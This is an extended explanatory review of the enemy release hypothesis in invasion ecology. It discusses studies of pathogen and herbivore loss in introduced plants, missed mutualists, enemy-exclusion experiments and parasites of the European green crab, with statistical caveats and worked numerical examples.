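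Random inconsistency would tend to hide a correlation, not create one. A bias that affects both pathogen loss and listing could create one, depending on its direction. If states list plants after they spread, widespread plants will be on more lists, but they also collect more pathogens. Mitchell and colleagues studied 124 of the 473 plants and estimated that the share of pathogens missing was about half as large for plants with the largest American ranges as for those with the smallest. Range size would therefore tend to make widely listed plants look less released, which is the opposite of what Mitchell and Power found. Time since introduction should work the same way, because older arrivals have had longer to collect pathogens and to get onto lists.

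Other biases could produce the correlation. Crops lose a smaller share of their pathogens than wild plants do, and a state is unlikely to outlaw a plant that its farmers sell. If crops rarely appear on weed lists, plants with smaller losses will look less harmful even if pathogens have no effect on weediness. Ruling this out would require showing that the correlation holds among wild plants alone. Notorious weeds may also have longer pathogen lists in Europe because researchers have searched there for biological control agents, and longer lists would inflate the weeds' apparent losses.

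A plant's original habitat may affect both its diseases and its success as a weed. Plants from poor soils generally invest more in permanent defences. Plants from fertile soils tend to be nutritious and poorly defended, so they may suffer more from enemies at home and gain more by losing them. Blumenthal and Mitchell (2007) proposed this idea in *Testing the resource-enemy release hypothesis* and set out to examine it in 267 European species.

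In 2009 Blumenthal, Mitchell, Pyšek and Jarošík reported in *Synergy between pathogen release and resource availability in plant invasion* that plants adapted to plentiful resources lose more pathogen species when people introduce them elsewhere than plants adapted to scarce resources do. Mitchell and colleagues traced the difference to the native range, where the first group had over 50% more pathogens. The two groups did not clearly differ in the share of pathogens they lost. If one plant has 15 pathogens at home and another has 10, and both lose 80%, the first loses 12 and the second loses 8.

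Which of these numbers matters depends on the question. If each pathogen does similar harm, the first plant benefits more because it had more pathogens to lose. This is why Blumenthal and colleagues think that fertile conditions and pathogen loss could favour the same species and reinforce each other. But a fast-growing plant from fertile soil is also well suited to a fertilised field, and might become a weed there even if it kept all its pathogens. In that case, the number of pathogens it lost would reflect its original habitat without explaining its success.

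Mitchell and Power describe the more harmful plants as "more completely released", which suggests they meant the share of pathogens lost rather than the number. A plant's resource needs had little effect on that share among the 124 plants, so habitat may explain less of the weed correlation than the difference in numbers lost would suggest. A good test would compare plants from similar habitats that lost different shares of their pathogens.

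A species count also doesn't measure virulence, the V in the formula for R. Goss and colleagues note that disease often limits crop yields, but few pathogens are known to regulate populations of invasive plants. They suggest that some invaders tolerate infection, producing nearly as many seeds as healthy plants do. Such a plant would gain little from losing a pathogen. Researchers who tested how European beachgrass responds to soil organisms found no sign of release, even though the plant had lost many pathogens.

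### North American plants in Europe

If losing pathogens helps plants spread, the pattern should also appear in North American plants introduced to Europe. *Release from foliar and floral fungal pathogen species* (van Kleunen and Fischer, 2009) examined 140 of these species using a global database of fungi and their host plants. The plants had escaped 58% of the fungi that infect their leaves and flowers at home, much less than the 95% for European plants in the United States. The two studies used different data, so some of the gap may come from differences in the records.

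van Kleunen and Fischer then asked whether the missing fungi were absent from Europe or only unrecorded on these particular plants. Most of them were already in Europe, living on other species. When van Kleunen and Fischer counted a fungus as escaped only if it had no European record on any plant, the figure fell from 58% to 10.3%. In other words, out of 100 fungal species that infect a plant in North America, about 42 also infect it in Europe, 48 live in Europe but have been reported only on other hosts, and 10 are missing from the continent.

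The plant may really be free of those 48 fungi for now, perhaps because they live in other habitats or because the European strains attack other hosts. If so, 58% is the better estimate of its current relief. But a fungus already on the continent could reach the plant at any time, or may already be infecting it unreported, so the 10.3% figure is a better guide to how much of the loss is secure.

The escape rates for European plants in the United States are of the first kind, based on records for each plant. If the same proportions applied here, the 95% loss of fungi would fall to about 17%. There is no reason to expect the proportions to match, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of a loss.

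The fungi that the North American plants escaped were also mainly rare, affecting only a few populations at home. This fits Colautti and colleagues' warning that a small founding group tends to leave behind the enemies that matter least. Van Kleunen and Fischer acknowledge that a plant may still have escaped a particular fungus that controlled it at home, which a count of species would not reveal.

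Van Kleunen and Fischer's main result was that the North American plants that had spread furthest in Europe had escaped a smaller share of their fungi, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. This appears to contradict Mitchell and Power because van Kleunen and Fischer measured success by geographic spread, while Mitchell and Power measured it by reputation as a harmful weed. When Mitchell and colleagues looked at geographic range in the American data, they found the same negative relationship as in Europe.

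Spread itself could explain the negative relationship, even if pathogens do not help plants spread. As a plant moves into new areas, it meets more local plants and their diseases, which would reduce its freedom from pathogens even if that freedom had initially helped it spread. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects. Van Kleunen and Fischer's result removes a piece of evidence that the hypothesis would have needed, but it does not show that losing pathogens is useless to a spreading plant. Records of each plant's pathogens before and after its main expansion would be more informative.

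Two newer approaches might improve on disease records. One is to compare fungal DNA in leaves, which detects infections that nobody has reported. *Invasive Buffelgrass, Cenchrus ciliaris, Balances Opportunistic Acquisition of Foliar fungi With Host and Environmental Filtering in Its Introduced Range* did this for a grass native to Kenya and introduced to the United States. Individual plants had an average of 16 types of leaf fungus in the United States and 14 in Kenya, a difference that was not significant. Only about a third of all the types occurred in both countries. These counts include harmless fungi, so the grass may still have lost pathogens, but they show that an introduced plant does not necessarily have fewer types of fungus in its leaves.

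The other approach uses the date of introduction to measure how long the losses last. Mitchell and colleagues found that plants introduced 400 years ago had about six times as many pathogens in the United States as those introduced 40 years ago. The oldest arrivals still had 60% fewer pathogens than in Europe, with no sign that the number was levelling off.

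## Leaf damage on the same plants in Europe and Australia

Disease records show which pathogens a plant has, but rarely how much harm they do. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) measured leaf damage directly on 16 European plant species that also grow wild in Australia. All are herbaceous (non-woody), and six, including St John's wort and field bindweed, are on an Australian list of invasive weeds.

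The team chose plants that are widespread on both continents. They excluded any that Australians were controlling with imported enemies, because those enemies would have reversed some of the enemy loss. More than 25 species qualified, but the team found only 16 of them on both continents.

### Scoring the leaves

The team surveyed five European sites between Madrid and Tartu in Estonia, and seven Australian sites between Brisbane and Hobart, during the 2019 growing seasons. No site had all 16 species. For each species present, the team aimed to score ten leaves on at least 12 plants. They walked in a randomly chosen direction and took the first plant they met, which kept them from choosing plants because they looked healthy or badly eaten. On each plant, they worked down the stem from the highest fully grown leaf.

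Xirocostas scored every leaf by eye, estimating the percentage of tissue that animals had chewed, mined, sucked or otherwise damaged. If a different person had scored each continent, differences in how they scored could have looked like differences in damage. Xirocostas had trained on images of leaves with known damage, and digital measurements of some leaves from each continent were within 1% of the estimates.

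The 11,600 estimates gave a log response ratio of 1.88, meaning 6.55 times as much damage in Europe as in Australia. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.66, or from about three times to 14 times as much. "Roughly sevenfold" is therefore a loose estimate of the difference, though Europe clearly had more damage.

All 16 species had more leaf damage in Europe than in Australia, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them individually. For the other eight, the difference may be small, or the samples may have been too small to detect it. If each species were equally likely to have more damage on either continent, the chance of all 16 having more on the same one would be about 1 in 33,000. But that calculation treats the species as independent, and they grew at the same few sites, so one poor season for insects in south-eastern Australia would have lowered the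 damage on all of them.

All the native sites were in Europe and all the introduced sites were in Australia, so no statistical model can fully separate the effect of being introduced from the effect of being in Australia. Measuring native Australian plants at the same sites would have helped, because background levels of damage can differ a lot between regions. *Phytophagous Insects on Native and Non-Native Host Plants* reports an average damage index of 4.88 on introduced plants in the Netherlands and 2.19 on native plants in Japan. A Japanese plant could therefore suffer more damage in the Netherlands than at home, even though Dutch insects damage native plants more than introduced ones.

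A ratio also doesn't show how much leaf was lost. A fall from 13% damage to 2% and a fall from 1.3% to 0.2% are both 6.5-fold, but the second would probably make little difference to the plant. Rare outbreaks may matter more than the average, and a study of a single season can miss them. In *A Cross-continental Test of the Enemy Release Hypothesis*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2009) found about a third as much leaf damage on Norway maples in North America as in Europe. Very high damage occurred only in Europe, where nine sites lost between 10% and 51% of leaf area in at least one year. Adams and colleagues did not know whether the difference was enough to free the trees from control by their enemies. The Australian study can't show this for its plants either, because it did not measure their performance.

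### Eight predictors that failed

The 16 species differed in how much damage they had escaped, and Xirocostas and colleagues tried to explain why. They expected less release in plants that had arrived earlier or spread more widely, because those plants would have met more herbivores. They also expected less release in warm and rainy places, because insects eat more when it is warm and some studies have found more leaf damage where rainfall is higher.

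| Predictor | Expected effect on release | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time since introduction | Weaker in older arrivals | 0.13 |
| Size of introduced range | Weaker in widespread plants | 0.66 |
| Mean annual temperature | Weaker where warmer | 0.84 |
| Temperature of the warmest quarter | Weaker where warmer | 0.68 |
| Annual precipitation | Weaker where wetter | 0.31 |
| Precipitation of the warmest quarter | Weaker where wetter | 0.32 |
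| Relative humidity | Stronger where more humid | 0.49 |
| Elevation | Stronger at higher sites | 0.95 |

None of the p-values is near the usual threshold of 0.05. For climate and elevation, the test was whether the gap in damage between the continents widened or narrowed along each gradient. The sites covered a fairly wide range, with mean annual temperatures from 5.3°C to 20.4°C and elevations from 2 to 1,353 metres. But there were only 12 sites, and all the plants at a site share the same weather.

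With 16 species, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the predictor has to explain about a quarter of the variation in the sample. If a predictor truly explained 9% of the variation, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the predictor would have to explain about 42%. Time since introduction explained 16% of the variation in this sample, which is consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

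Xirocostas and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to reveal effects of climate, but they note that it did show that plants introduced earlier now occupy larger areas of Australia (p = 0.01). That relationship was strong, accounting for 36% of the variation before adjustment for sample size, so finding it doesn't show that the study could have found a weaker one. It also relied on introduction dates and maps, not leaf measurements. The estimates of release were noisier than the dates and maps, which makes any relationship with them harder to detect.

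The choice of plants probably also narrowed the range of introduction dates. British settlement of Australia began in 1788, so few European plants can have been there for much more than 230 years, and a search for widespread species will tend to miss recent arrivals. Mitchell and colleagues found that pathogens built up over a longer span, from 40 to 400 years. A 2007 meta-analysis by Hawkes found the strongest enemy release in plants introduced less than 50 years ago.

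*No release for the wicked* (Schultheis, Berardi and Lau, 2015) reports a larger experiment, which grew 61 species under the same conditions in common gardens and recorded damage over three years. Introduced plants suffered more damage if their species had arrived earlier or spread further. The experiment measured damage only in the introduced range, so it cannot show how much each species had escaped its enemies. Still, it suggests that the Australian study may have found no effect of time because its sample was limited.

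Xirocostas and colleagues infer that biological control should be equally likely to work in any climate, and however long ago the weed arrived. Their results are too weak to support this, because they did not test any control agents, and an effect too small to detect with 16 species could still matter to someone choosing where to release an agent.

### Leaf traits

*In poor taste* (Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten traits that make leaves harder or less rewarding to eat could predict release in the same 16 species. The traits included physical ones, such as hair density and leaf mass per area, which is higher in thick or dense leaves, and chemical ones, such as phenolic compounds and cyanogens, which release cyanide when an animal damages the leaf. The study found no evidence that any single trait, or any combined score for physical, chemical or total defence, predicted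 release.

The small sample limits this result too, but a trait might also fail to predict release because release is a ratio of damage in two ranges, so a defence that works equally well in both cancels out. Suppose hairs halve leaf damage, from 10% to 5% at home and from 2% to 1% abroad. Hairy and smooth-leaved plants would then both suffer five times as much damage at home as abroad. To predict release, a defence has to work better in one range than the other, as a toxin might if specialists at home have evolved to tolerate it and generalists abroad have not.

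The team may also have measured the wrong defences. *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* warns that herbivores may not respond to the traits researchers choose to measure, and recommends checking with feeding trials. That study offered five common herbivore species a choice between leaves from a South African beach daisy's source population and leaves from its introduced population in Australia.

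### Global comparisons of leaf damage

Results from much larger datasets are less consistent than those from the 16 plants in Australia. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude*, compiled leaf-damage data from 1960 to 2018 for 1,098 plant species. They compared introduced plants with native plants across the whole dataset, with the same species in their native ranges, and with native species in the same community. Damage was often lower on introduced plants, but the difference was significant only for woody ones.

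This seems to conflict with the Australian study, in which plants without woody stems had the large difference. That is partly because two of the three global comparisons compared introduced species with different, native species, so they did not test enemy loss. Xu and colleagues also combined data from many sources, and differences in how people choose and score leaves can hide a real effect. A non-significant result for herbs worldwide also does not mean that herbs in one region did not escape any enemies.

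Xu and colleagues found no change in release with latitude, either in the damage data or in two further analyses of the size of the difference. The climate tests in Australia also found no pattern, but Xu and colleagues had many more species, so their result is better evidence against a strong general pattern. Individual species can still show one. In *Biogeography of a plant invasion*, damage changed differently with latitude in the native and invasive lineages of one wetland grass. Researchers found no genetic basis for this when they grew the lineages in a common garden, so local conditions probably caused it. An average over 1,098 species could hide many such cases if their gradients run in different directions.

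A second global study is harder to reconcile with the Australian results. *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* (Galmán, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found no overall difference in damage between native plants and established introduced plants. Its data came from 788 populations of 504 species, which a network of researchers surveyed using a common protocol. According to an earlier version, *Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory* (2024), both groups had lost about 5% of their tissue. Damage was also about equally uneven in the two groups, so introduced plants were not escaping by having the damage concentrated on a few individuals. *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* likewise found no significant difference in damage between native and introduced species in one pooled estimate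 from eight datasets.

Most of that study compares different species, but Galmán and colleagues also compared ten species across both ranges and again found similar damage in each. Everyone followed the same protocol, so uneven methods cannot explain this. Galmán and colleagues suggest that release may fade once a plant is established. That could be true in general, but the European plants in Australia are established too, and they had far less damage than at home. Release seems more likely to depend on the species and the region. Xirocostas and colleagues suggest looking next at how closely an introduced plant is related to its neighbours, since insects may switch more readily to a relative of their usual host.

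### Fewer pollinators too

A plant introduced without its insects loses pollinators as well as pests. The missed mutualist hypothesis is the idea that introduced species lose their mutualists, the species with which they exchange benefits. In May 2022, Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis*, found only three papers that mentioned it, compared with 1,084 that mentioned enemy release. They pooled the few studies that had counted pollinators or seed dispersers in both the native and introduced ranges. Plants had 1.9 times as many mutualist species in their native range, based on eight plant species, and 2.3 times as many interactions per unit of time, based on nine.

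Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2024), in *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies*, studied the pollinators of ten plants that depend on animals for pollination, during the same 2019 season as the leaf survey. They watched flowers in 486 sessions of 15 minutes each and counted a visit whenever an insect or other invertebrate touched a flower's reproductive parts. After adjusting for the number of flowers, they found that plants received 2.6 times as many visits in Europe as in Australia, from 1.8 times as many kinds of visitor. Bird's-foot trefoil had six kinds of visitor in Europe and none in Australia.

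These were potential pollinator visits, since the team could not see whether an insect had successfully moved pollen. The raw totals were 1,592 visits in Europe and 1,060 in Australia, and fewer beetle visits accounted for more than 60% of the drop. Visits by bees and wasps fell by only about a quarter. If bees do most of the pollinating for these plants, the plants may have lost less pollination than the 2.6-fold difference suggests.

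Other plants still have pollinators in the regions they invade. *No evidence for missed mutualists in an invasive plant* reports 15 potential pollinator species on sicklepod in its native region and 11 in the invaded one. Honeybees and stingless bees were the most important pollinators in both regions.

The ten plants studied in Europe and Australia had 5.8 times as much leaf damage at home as abroad, but only 2.6 times as many flower visits, and the difference between the two ratios was statistically significant. Xirocostas and colleagues conclude that the benefits of losing enemies outweigh the harm of losing mutualists. The ratios can't show that, because they compare percentages of leaf eaten with numbers of visits, and neither measures how well the plant does.

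Suppose a plant could make 100 flowers if nothing ate its leaves. At home, leaf damage reduces that by 12, and 80% of the remaining 88 set seed, giving about 70 successful flowers. Abroad, leaf damage reduces it by only two, but pollinators are scarcer and only 60% of the remaining 98 set seed, giving about 59. The plant has escaped five-sixths of the harm from its enemies and is still worse off. If there were still enough pollinators to keep the rate at 80%, it would have about 78, more than at home. The outcome depends on how much harm the enemies did at home and how many pollinator visits the plant can lose before fewer flowers set seed. The formula for R omits the second factor.

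Some plants can reproduce without pollinators. Hummingbirds pollinate tree tobacco in South America, but introduced populations in places without specialised bird pollinators have switched to fertilising themselves. Helpful soil organisms may be harder to replace. Moles and colleagues describe an experiment in which lodgepole pine seedlings in sterile soil gained twice as much weight when researchers added soil from the native range as when they added soil from the introduced range. Soil from the native range would normally contain some of the pine's enemies as well as its helpful fungi, so the fungi seem to have mattered more in this case.

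Studies of established plants probably make the exchange look better than it usually is, because they leave out plants that failed. Moles and colleagues point out that a plant that died out for lack of pollinators or soil fungi cannot be in the sample, so the average loss of mutualists is likely to be too low. Plants that local insects destroyed soon after arrival are also missing, so the average escape from damage is likely to be too high.

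## Studies of whether losing enemies improves performance

Parasite lists and leaf-damage scores show what an introduced species has escaped, but not how much the escape improves its performance. The strongest test of this benefit is to run the same enemy-exclusion experiment in both the native and the introduced range.

### Excluding enemies in both ranges

The enemy release hypothesis predicts that protection from enemies will help more in the native range, as in this invented example, where the numbers are seedlings per plot:

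| | Exposed to enemies | Protected | Gain from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native range | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Introduced range | 45 | 50 | 5 |

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of protection depends on the range. The evidence for release is the difference between the two gains, so that difference needs its own test, even if the gain is significant at home and not abroad. If the gains were 30 seedlings at home and 20 abroad, each with a standard error of 14, only the gain at home would be significant. But the difference of 10 seedlings would have a standard error of about 20, and could easily be due to chance.

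### Release in soapbush and cheatgrass

Soapbush, a shrub from Central and South America, does not grow in forest in its native range, but it invades forest in Hawaii. DeWalt, Denslow and Ickes (2004), in *Natural‐enemy release facilitates habitat expansion of the invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta*, tested whether enemies explain the difference. They planted soapbush in shaded understory and on open ground in both Costa Rica and Hawaii, then sprayed the plants with insecticide, fungicide, both, or only water.

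In the Costa Rican understory, survival rose by 12% with insecticide, 19% with fungicide and 41% with both. Spraying made no difference to survival on open ground in Costa Rica or in either habitat in Hawaii. Fungicide also made the surviving plants grow faster in both Costa Rican habitats, but not in Hawaii.

The gain from using both insecticide and fungicide was larger than the two separate gains added together. One reason may be that a plant protected from only one of these enemies can still be killed by the other. An experiment that excluded only one kind of enemy would have underestimated how much soapbush benefits from losing its enemies.

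Unsprayed plants in Costa Rica had lost five times as much leaf area as those in Hawaii, with about the same damage in shade as in the open. Yet enemies reduced survival only in the shade, probably because shaded plants have too little light to replace lost leaves quickly. A leaf survey like the one in Europe and Australia would have found similar damage in the two habitats and missed the difference in survival.

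DeWalt (2003) tested whether Hawaiian soapbush had also evolved to cope better with shade by growing plants from Hawaii and Costa Rica together under bright and dim light. The two groups showed few important differences in growth or photosynthesis. This fits regulatory release, which is immediate, better than an evolved change. But the Hawaiian and Costa Rican populations were genetically quite different, so the Hawaiian plants may have come from another part of the native range, where enemies could do more or less harm than in Costa Rica.

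Soapbush escaped insects and fungi that mostly stayed behind, whereas cheatgrass seems to have escaped a kind of enemy that is common in both its native and invaded ranges. This annual grass from Eurasia and northern Africa dominates at least 650,000 square kilometres in and around the Great Basin, a desert region of the western United States. Rodents eat its seeds on both continents. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum* (Lucero, Schaffner and colleagues, 2019) compared the rodents' effects at four sites in Iran and five in the Great Basin.

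At each site, the team installed seven sets of three wire cages. One cage in each set kept rodents out, and another had a hole that let them in. Both received 100 cheatgrass seeds, buried about half a centimetre deep to keep birds and insects from taking them. The third cage kept rodents out but received no seeds, which showed how many seedlings came from seed already in the soil. The team counted the seedlings a year later.

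| Cage | Seedlings in Iran | Seedlings in the Great Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to rodents, seeds added | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| Open to rodents, seeds added | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Closed to rodents, no seeds added | 2.6 | 0.05 |

Rodents reduced the number of seedlings by 59% in Iran but had no detectable effect in the Great Basin. The log response ratio of closed to open cages was 0.90 in Iran and 0.02 in the Great Basin. The interaction between region and cage type was highly significant.

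The low count in the closed Great Basin cages complicates the comparison. The seeds there were four years old and may have germinated less well than the fresh seeds used in Iran. A fungus that kills cheatgrass seeds also lives in the Great Basin but has never been found in Iran. Neither problem undermines the result for rodents, because the open and closed cages in each region received the same seeds. If Great Basin rodents had taken the same share as those in Iran, the open cages would have averaged about 4.6 seedlings instead of 11.

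But the cause of the low seedling count in the Great Basin does matter for what the result implies about the invasion. With rodents present, cheatgrass produced almost the same number of seedlings in both regions. If old seeds caused the low count, fresh ones would probably have done better in the Great Basin than in Iran. If the fungus caused it, cheatgrass escaped one enemy but encountered another, and gained nothing at this stage of its life. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it shows that cheatgrass escaped the effects of rodents, but not that this made it more abundant.

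A shortage of rodents does not explain the difference. Lucero and colleagues set out trays with three grams of seed each, and over three days rodents took an average of 2.28 grams per tray in the Great Basin and 0.78 grams in Iran. Great Basin rodents ate less cheatgrass (1.28 grams) than any of the three native grasses (2.3 to 2.9 grams). Rodents in Iran took cheatgrass about as readily as two of the three alternatives. The Great Basin's rodents are mostly native species that did not evolve alongside cheatgrass, and they may dislike its bristly, less nutritious seeds. A list of seed-eating animals would not reveal this form of escape, because the rodents are present but eat less cheatgrass than native grasses.

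The tray results don't fully explain the cage results, though. Great Basin rodents took more cheatgrass per tray than Iranian ones did, but left the seeds in the open cages almost untouched. Native seeds in neighbouring trays may have attracted the rodents to the cheatgrass trays. The study also took place where invasive plants covered less than 5% of the ground, so it concerns how cheatgrass first establishes. Rodents may behave differently once it dominates.

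### Escaping one enemy and keeping another

Common tansy is native to Europe and invasive in the United States, while Canada goldenrod is native to the United States and invasive in Europe. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* tested both plants on both continents against two kinds of enemy. Researchers planted gardens in Germany, Hungary and Montana, each with 90 plots of six plants, and each plot held one or both species. They sprayed half the plots with insecticide over two growing seasons, then dried and weighed the plants.

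The team tested the effect of soil organisms by collecting soil from the single-species plots in Hungary and Montana, sterilising half of each sample, and growing seedlings in both halves in greenhouses. The table gives the change in dry weight per plant when researchers excluded each kind of enemy.

| Plant | Enemies excluded | Native range | Introduced range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tansy growing alone | Insects | At least 10.4 g heavier | No effect |
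| Tansy growing with goldenrod | Insects | No effect | No effect |
| Tansy | Soil organisms | 0.26 g heavier | 0.22 g heavier |
| Goldenrod | Insects | No effect | No effect |
| Goldenrod | Soil organisms | 0.23 g heavier | No significant effect |

Tansy had escaped the effects of insects but not of soil organisms. Goldenrod had escaped the effects of soil organisms, but it had no insect effects to escape because insects had not reduced its weight at home. The key interactions were statistically significant for tansy with insects (p = 0.002) and for goldenrod with soil organisms (p < 0.001). A team that used only insecticide would have concluded that tansy benefits from release and goldenrod doesn't, and a team that only sterilised soil would have concluded the opposite.

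The evidence about competition is weaker. Insecticide helped European tansy only where goldenrod was absent, and the researchers concluded that tansy's escape from insects depends on its neighbours. That conclusion requires the effect of goldenrod to differ between the continents, but the direct test of this three-way interaction was far from significant (p = 0.44). The data do support the simpler claim that insecticide's effect on tansy depends on whether goldenrod is present (p = 0.024).

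In Montana, unsprayed tansy weighed about 45 grams more with goldenrod than without it. Insecticide didn't help tansy growing alone there, so insects don't seem to have been holding it back. The suggested explanation, that goldenrod shields tansy from insects, is therefore unlikely to account for the extra weight.

European beachgrass lost most of its harmful root nematodes when people introduced it to California, but apparently did not benefit. Experiments in the Netherlands, part of its native range, had shown that nematodes and fungi in the soil stunt its growth. Beckstead and Parker (2003), in *Invasiveness of Ammophila arenaria*, designed a greenhouse experiment to match the Dutch ones, using sterilised and unsterilised soil from around the roots of Californian beachgrass.

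Organisms in the Californian soil reduced germination by 12 to 16% and seedling survival by 7 to 13%. After six weeks, plants in unsterilised soil weighed up to 81% less than those in sterilised soil. The effects on weight after six and 12 weeks were nearly the same as in the Netherlands. Beckstead and Parker found almost no harmful nematodes in California, but found several common disease-causing fungi.

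The total burden in the formula for R was therefore about the same in both ranges, even though one group of enemies had almost disappeared. Californian fungi may do more harm than Dutch ones, or nematodes may add little where fungal damage is already severe. This is weaker evidence than a simultaneous experiment in both ranges would give, because differences between the Californian and Dutch greenhouses, seeds or soils could have hidden some release. Sterilising soil kills helpful organisms as well as harmful ones, so this study and the goldenrod experiment both measured the net effect of everything living in the soil.

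The same grass may fare differently in other places. Knevel, Lans and colleagues (2004), in *Release from native root herbivores and biotic resistance by soil pathogens*, grew it in soil from Europe and South Africa. They concluded that in South Africa it has escaped the animals that eat its roots at home, but local soil pathogens hold it back. Whether the grass benefits overall depends on which effect is larger, so it would be misleading to draw one conclusion about release for the whole species.

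### Better performance for other reasons

With or without insecticide, tansy weighed at least 64 grams more in Montana than in either European garden, and goldenrod weighed about 20 grams more in Europe than in Montana. Insecticide should have removed most of these differences if insects had caused them. Release from soil organisms might explain some of goldenrod's extra weight in Europe, but not tansy's in Montana, because soil organisms harmed tansy about equally on both continents. Climate, soil fertility and inherited differences between the populations could all have contributed.

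An experiment on the jumping gall wasp shows how a survey can lead researchers to overestimate the effect of enemies. The wasp lays its eggs on oaks, which form small growths called galls around its larvae. According to a profile by Prior and Hulcr, it is native to the western United States, from Texas to Washington State, and in western Canada it has only one host, the Garry oak, which grows mostly on Vancouver Island. People introduced the wasp just north of its native range. Its main enemies in this research are parasitoids that attack the young wasps inside the galls.

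In *Does enemy loss cause release?* (2013), Prior and Hellmann surveyed a gall wasp in its native and introduced ranges and kept parasitoids away from some galls in each. The wasp did better and suffered fewer parasitoid attacks in its introduced range, as the enemy release hypothesis predicts. But even the wasps they protected from parasitoids died more often in the native range than in the introduced one. Prior and Hellmann conclude that the wasp had experienced some release, but that other factors contributed to its success. The oaks in the introduced range may suit it better.

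An earlier conference summary by Prior and Hellmann (2010) gives less support to enemy release. It reports that parasitoids were less common in the introduced range in only one of two survey years, and that excluding them helped the wasps more in the introduced range than in the native range. The two accounts may differ because later data changed the result, but both could also be right.

Suppose there are 100 young wasps in each range. In the native range, 60 die of causes other than parasitoids and parasitoids kill half of the remaining 40, leaving 20 survivors. In the introduced range, only 20 die of other causes and parasitoids kill 40% of the remaining 80, leaving 48. Parasitoids kill a smaller share of the available wasps in the introduced range, which looks like release, but removing parasitoids would save more wasps there (32) than in the native range (20), which looks like the opposite.

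In this example, survival is 2.4 times as high in the introduced range as in the native range. Fewer deaths from other causes double survival, and weaker parasitoids raise it by only another 20%. A survey could correctly find more wasps and fewer parasitoid attacks in the introduced range, but a researcher would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to weaker parasitoids.

Most of these studies measured weight, survival or seedling numbers over a few months or years. Improvements in these measures may not make a population grow faster, because a gain at one stage of life may make little difference to the number of adults later on. Williams, Auge and Maron (2010) modelled population growth in houndstongue, an invasive herb, using experiments in its native and introduced ranges. They manipulated its specialist enemies and disturbed the ground, then measured the effects at each stage of life.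 Escape from specialists contributed little to the plant's faster population growth in the introduced range. Its response to disturbance contributed much more, because other plants were slower to colonise disturbed ground there.

### Parasites and body size in the green crab

The evidence from the European green crab is correlational. Torchin, Lafferty and Kuris (2001), in *Release from parasites as natural enemies*, compared native crabs from sites between northern Norway and Gibraltar with introduced crabs from South Africa, Tasmania and both coasts of the United States. They measured the crabs and looked for parasites, but did not remove parasites from any population.

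The parasites of most interest were castrators, which prevent their hosts from reproducing. The main one is a barnacle that grows inside the crab and eventually stops it moulting, so the crab can't grow any further. Castrators infected an average of 16% of crabs in Europe and none in the introduced populations. Introduced crabs were on average 1.3 times as wide as European ones, and traps in the introduced range caught 1.6 times as much crab by weight as traps in Europe.

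The catch seems to have increased because the crabs were bigger, not because there were more of them. By the study's formula, a crab's weight rises with its width to the power of 2.88, so a crab 1.3 times as wide weighs about 2.1 times as much. If the average crab weighed that much more, a 1.6-fold increase in total weight would mean about a quarter fewer crabs per trap. The calculation is rough because an average width doesn't convert exactly into an average weight.

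The researchers also tested whether introduced crabs faced less predation. Crabs shed limbs to escape attack, so missing or regrowing limbs are a rough record of predation. About 32% of introduced crabs had lost limbs, compared with 24% in Europe, so there was no sign of release from predators.

Colautti and colleagues warn against inferring release merely because a species grows larger abroad and lacks its known enemies. The crab study offers stronger evidence because it also compared populations within Europe. Crabs were smaller and traps caught less where castrators were common. Castrator prevalence accounted for 64% of the variation in average crab width across 11 European sites, and 36% of the variation in catch by weight across 12.

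Infected and uninfected crabs from the same places were about the same size, with an average difference of 0.2 millimetres in a paired comparison of only five sites. Even uninfected crabs were smaller where the parasitic barnacle was common, so something besides the barnacle stunting the crabs it infects must be involved.

A poor environment could make crabs both smaller and more prone to infection. Torchin and colleagues reject this explanation because the barnacle stops infected crabs from growing, so these crabs should still be smaller than their healthy neighbours, and they were not. But the lack of a size difference is just as puzzling if parasites are the cause. The team also recorded environmental quality only as degraded or not degraded, so they could have missed other differences, such as in food supply. They propose that resisting infection may use up resources, that the parasite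 may change the make-up of the population, or that healthy crabs may develop differently where infection is common. If resistance is the reason, introduced crabs may have benefited from no longer needing it, which would be compensatory release.

A comparison of two neighbouring Australian regions makes a role for parasites more plausible. In Victoria, tapeworm larvae infect about 67% of introduced green crabs, which are small and uncommon there. In Tasmania, the larvae infect about 6%, and the crabs are large and abundant. The ray in which the tapeworms mature is common off Victoria but absent off eastern Tasmania. Torchin and colleagues suggest that the tapeworms make crabs easier for predators to catch. The evidence is still correlational, because neighbouring regions can differ in many other ways.

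The other case is an accidental experiment in Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast. In the early 1960s, oyster shipments from the Gulf of Mexico brought in mud crabs carrying a castrating barnacle. The barnacle infected two abundant local crab species, and both soon became rare. A third species, which the barnacle couldn't infect, went from rare to dominant. This contrast makes a general decline in the bay's conditions an unlikely cause, and suggests that castrating parasites can reduce a crab's numbers as well as its size. But a parasite may do more harm to hosts that have never met it than to those that evolved with it, so the Chesapeake case may overstate the harm green crabs escaped by leaving Europe.

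### How much a species has to gain

A species can benefit from regulatory release only to the extent that enemies held it back in its native range. In Torchin and Mitchell's formula for R, the total burden abroad can fall to zero but not normally below it, so release cannot exceed the effect enemies had in the native range. If enemies reduce a plant's weight by 5 grams at home, losing all of them directly adds 5 grams.

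In 2015 Kirsten Prior, who had run the gall wasp experiments, and several colleagues estimated the effects of native enemies in a meta-analysis of 170 studies. They looked for experiments that removed enemies from native species in their natural surroundings and measured the effect on a population's abundance or total biomass. They left out farm experiments, introduced species, and studies that added enemies, since these might not reflect the role of enemies in an intact native community.

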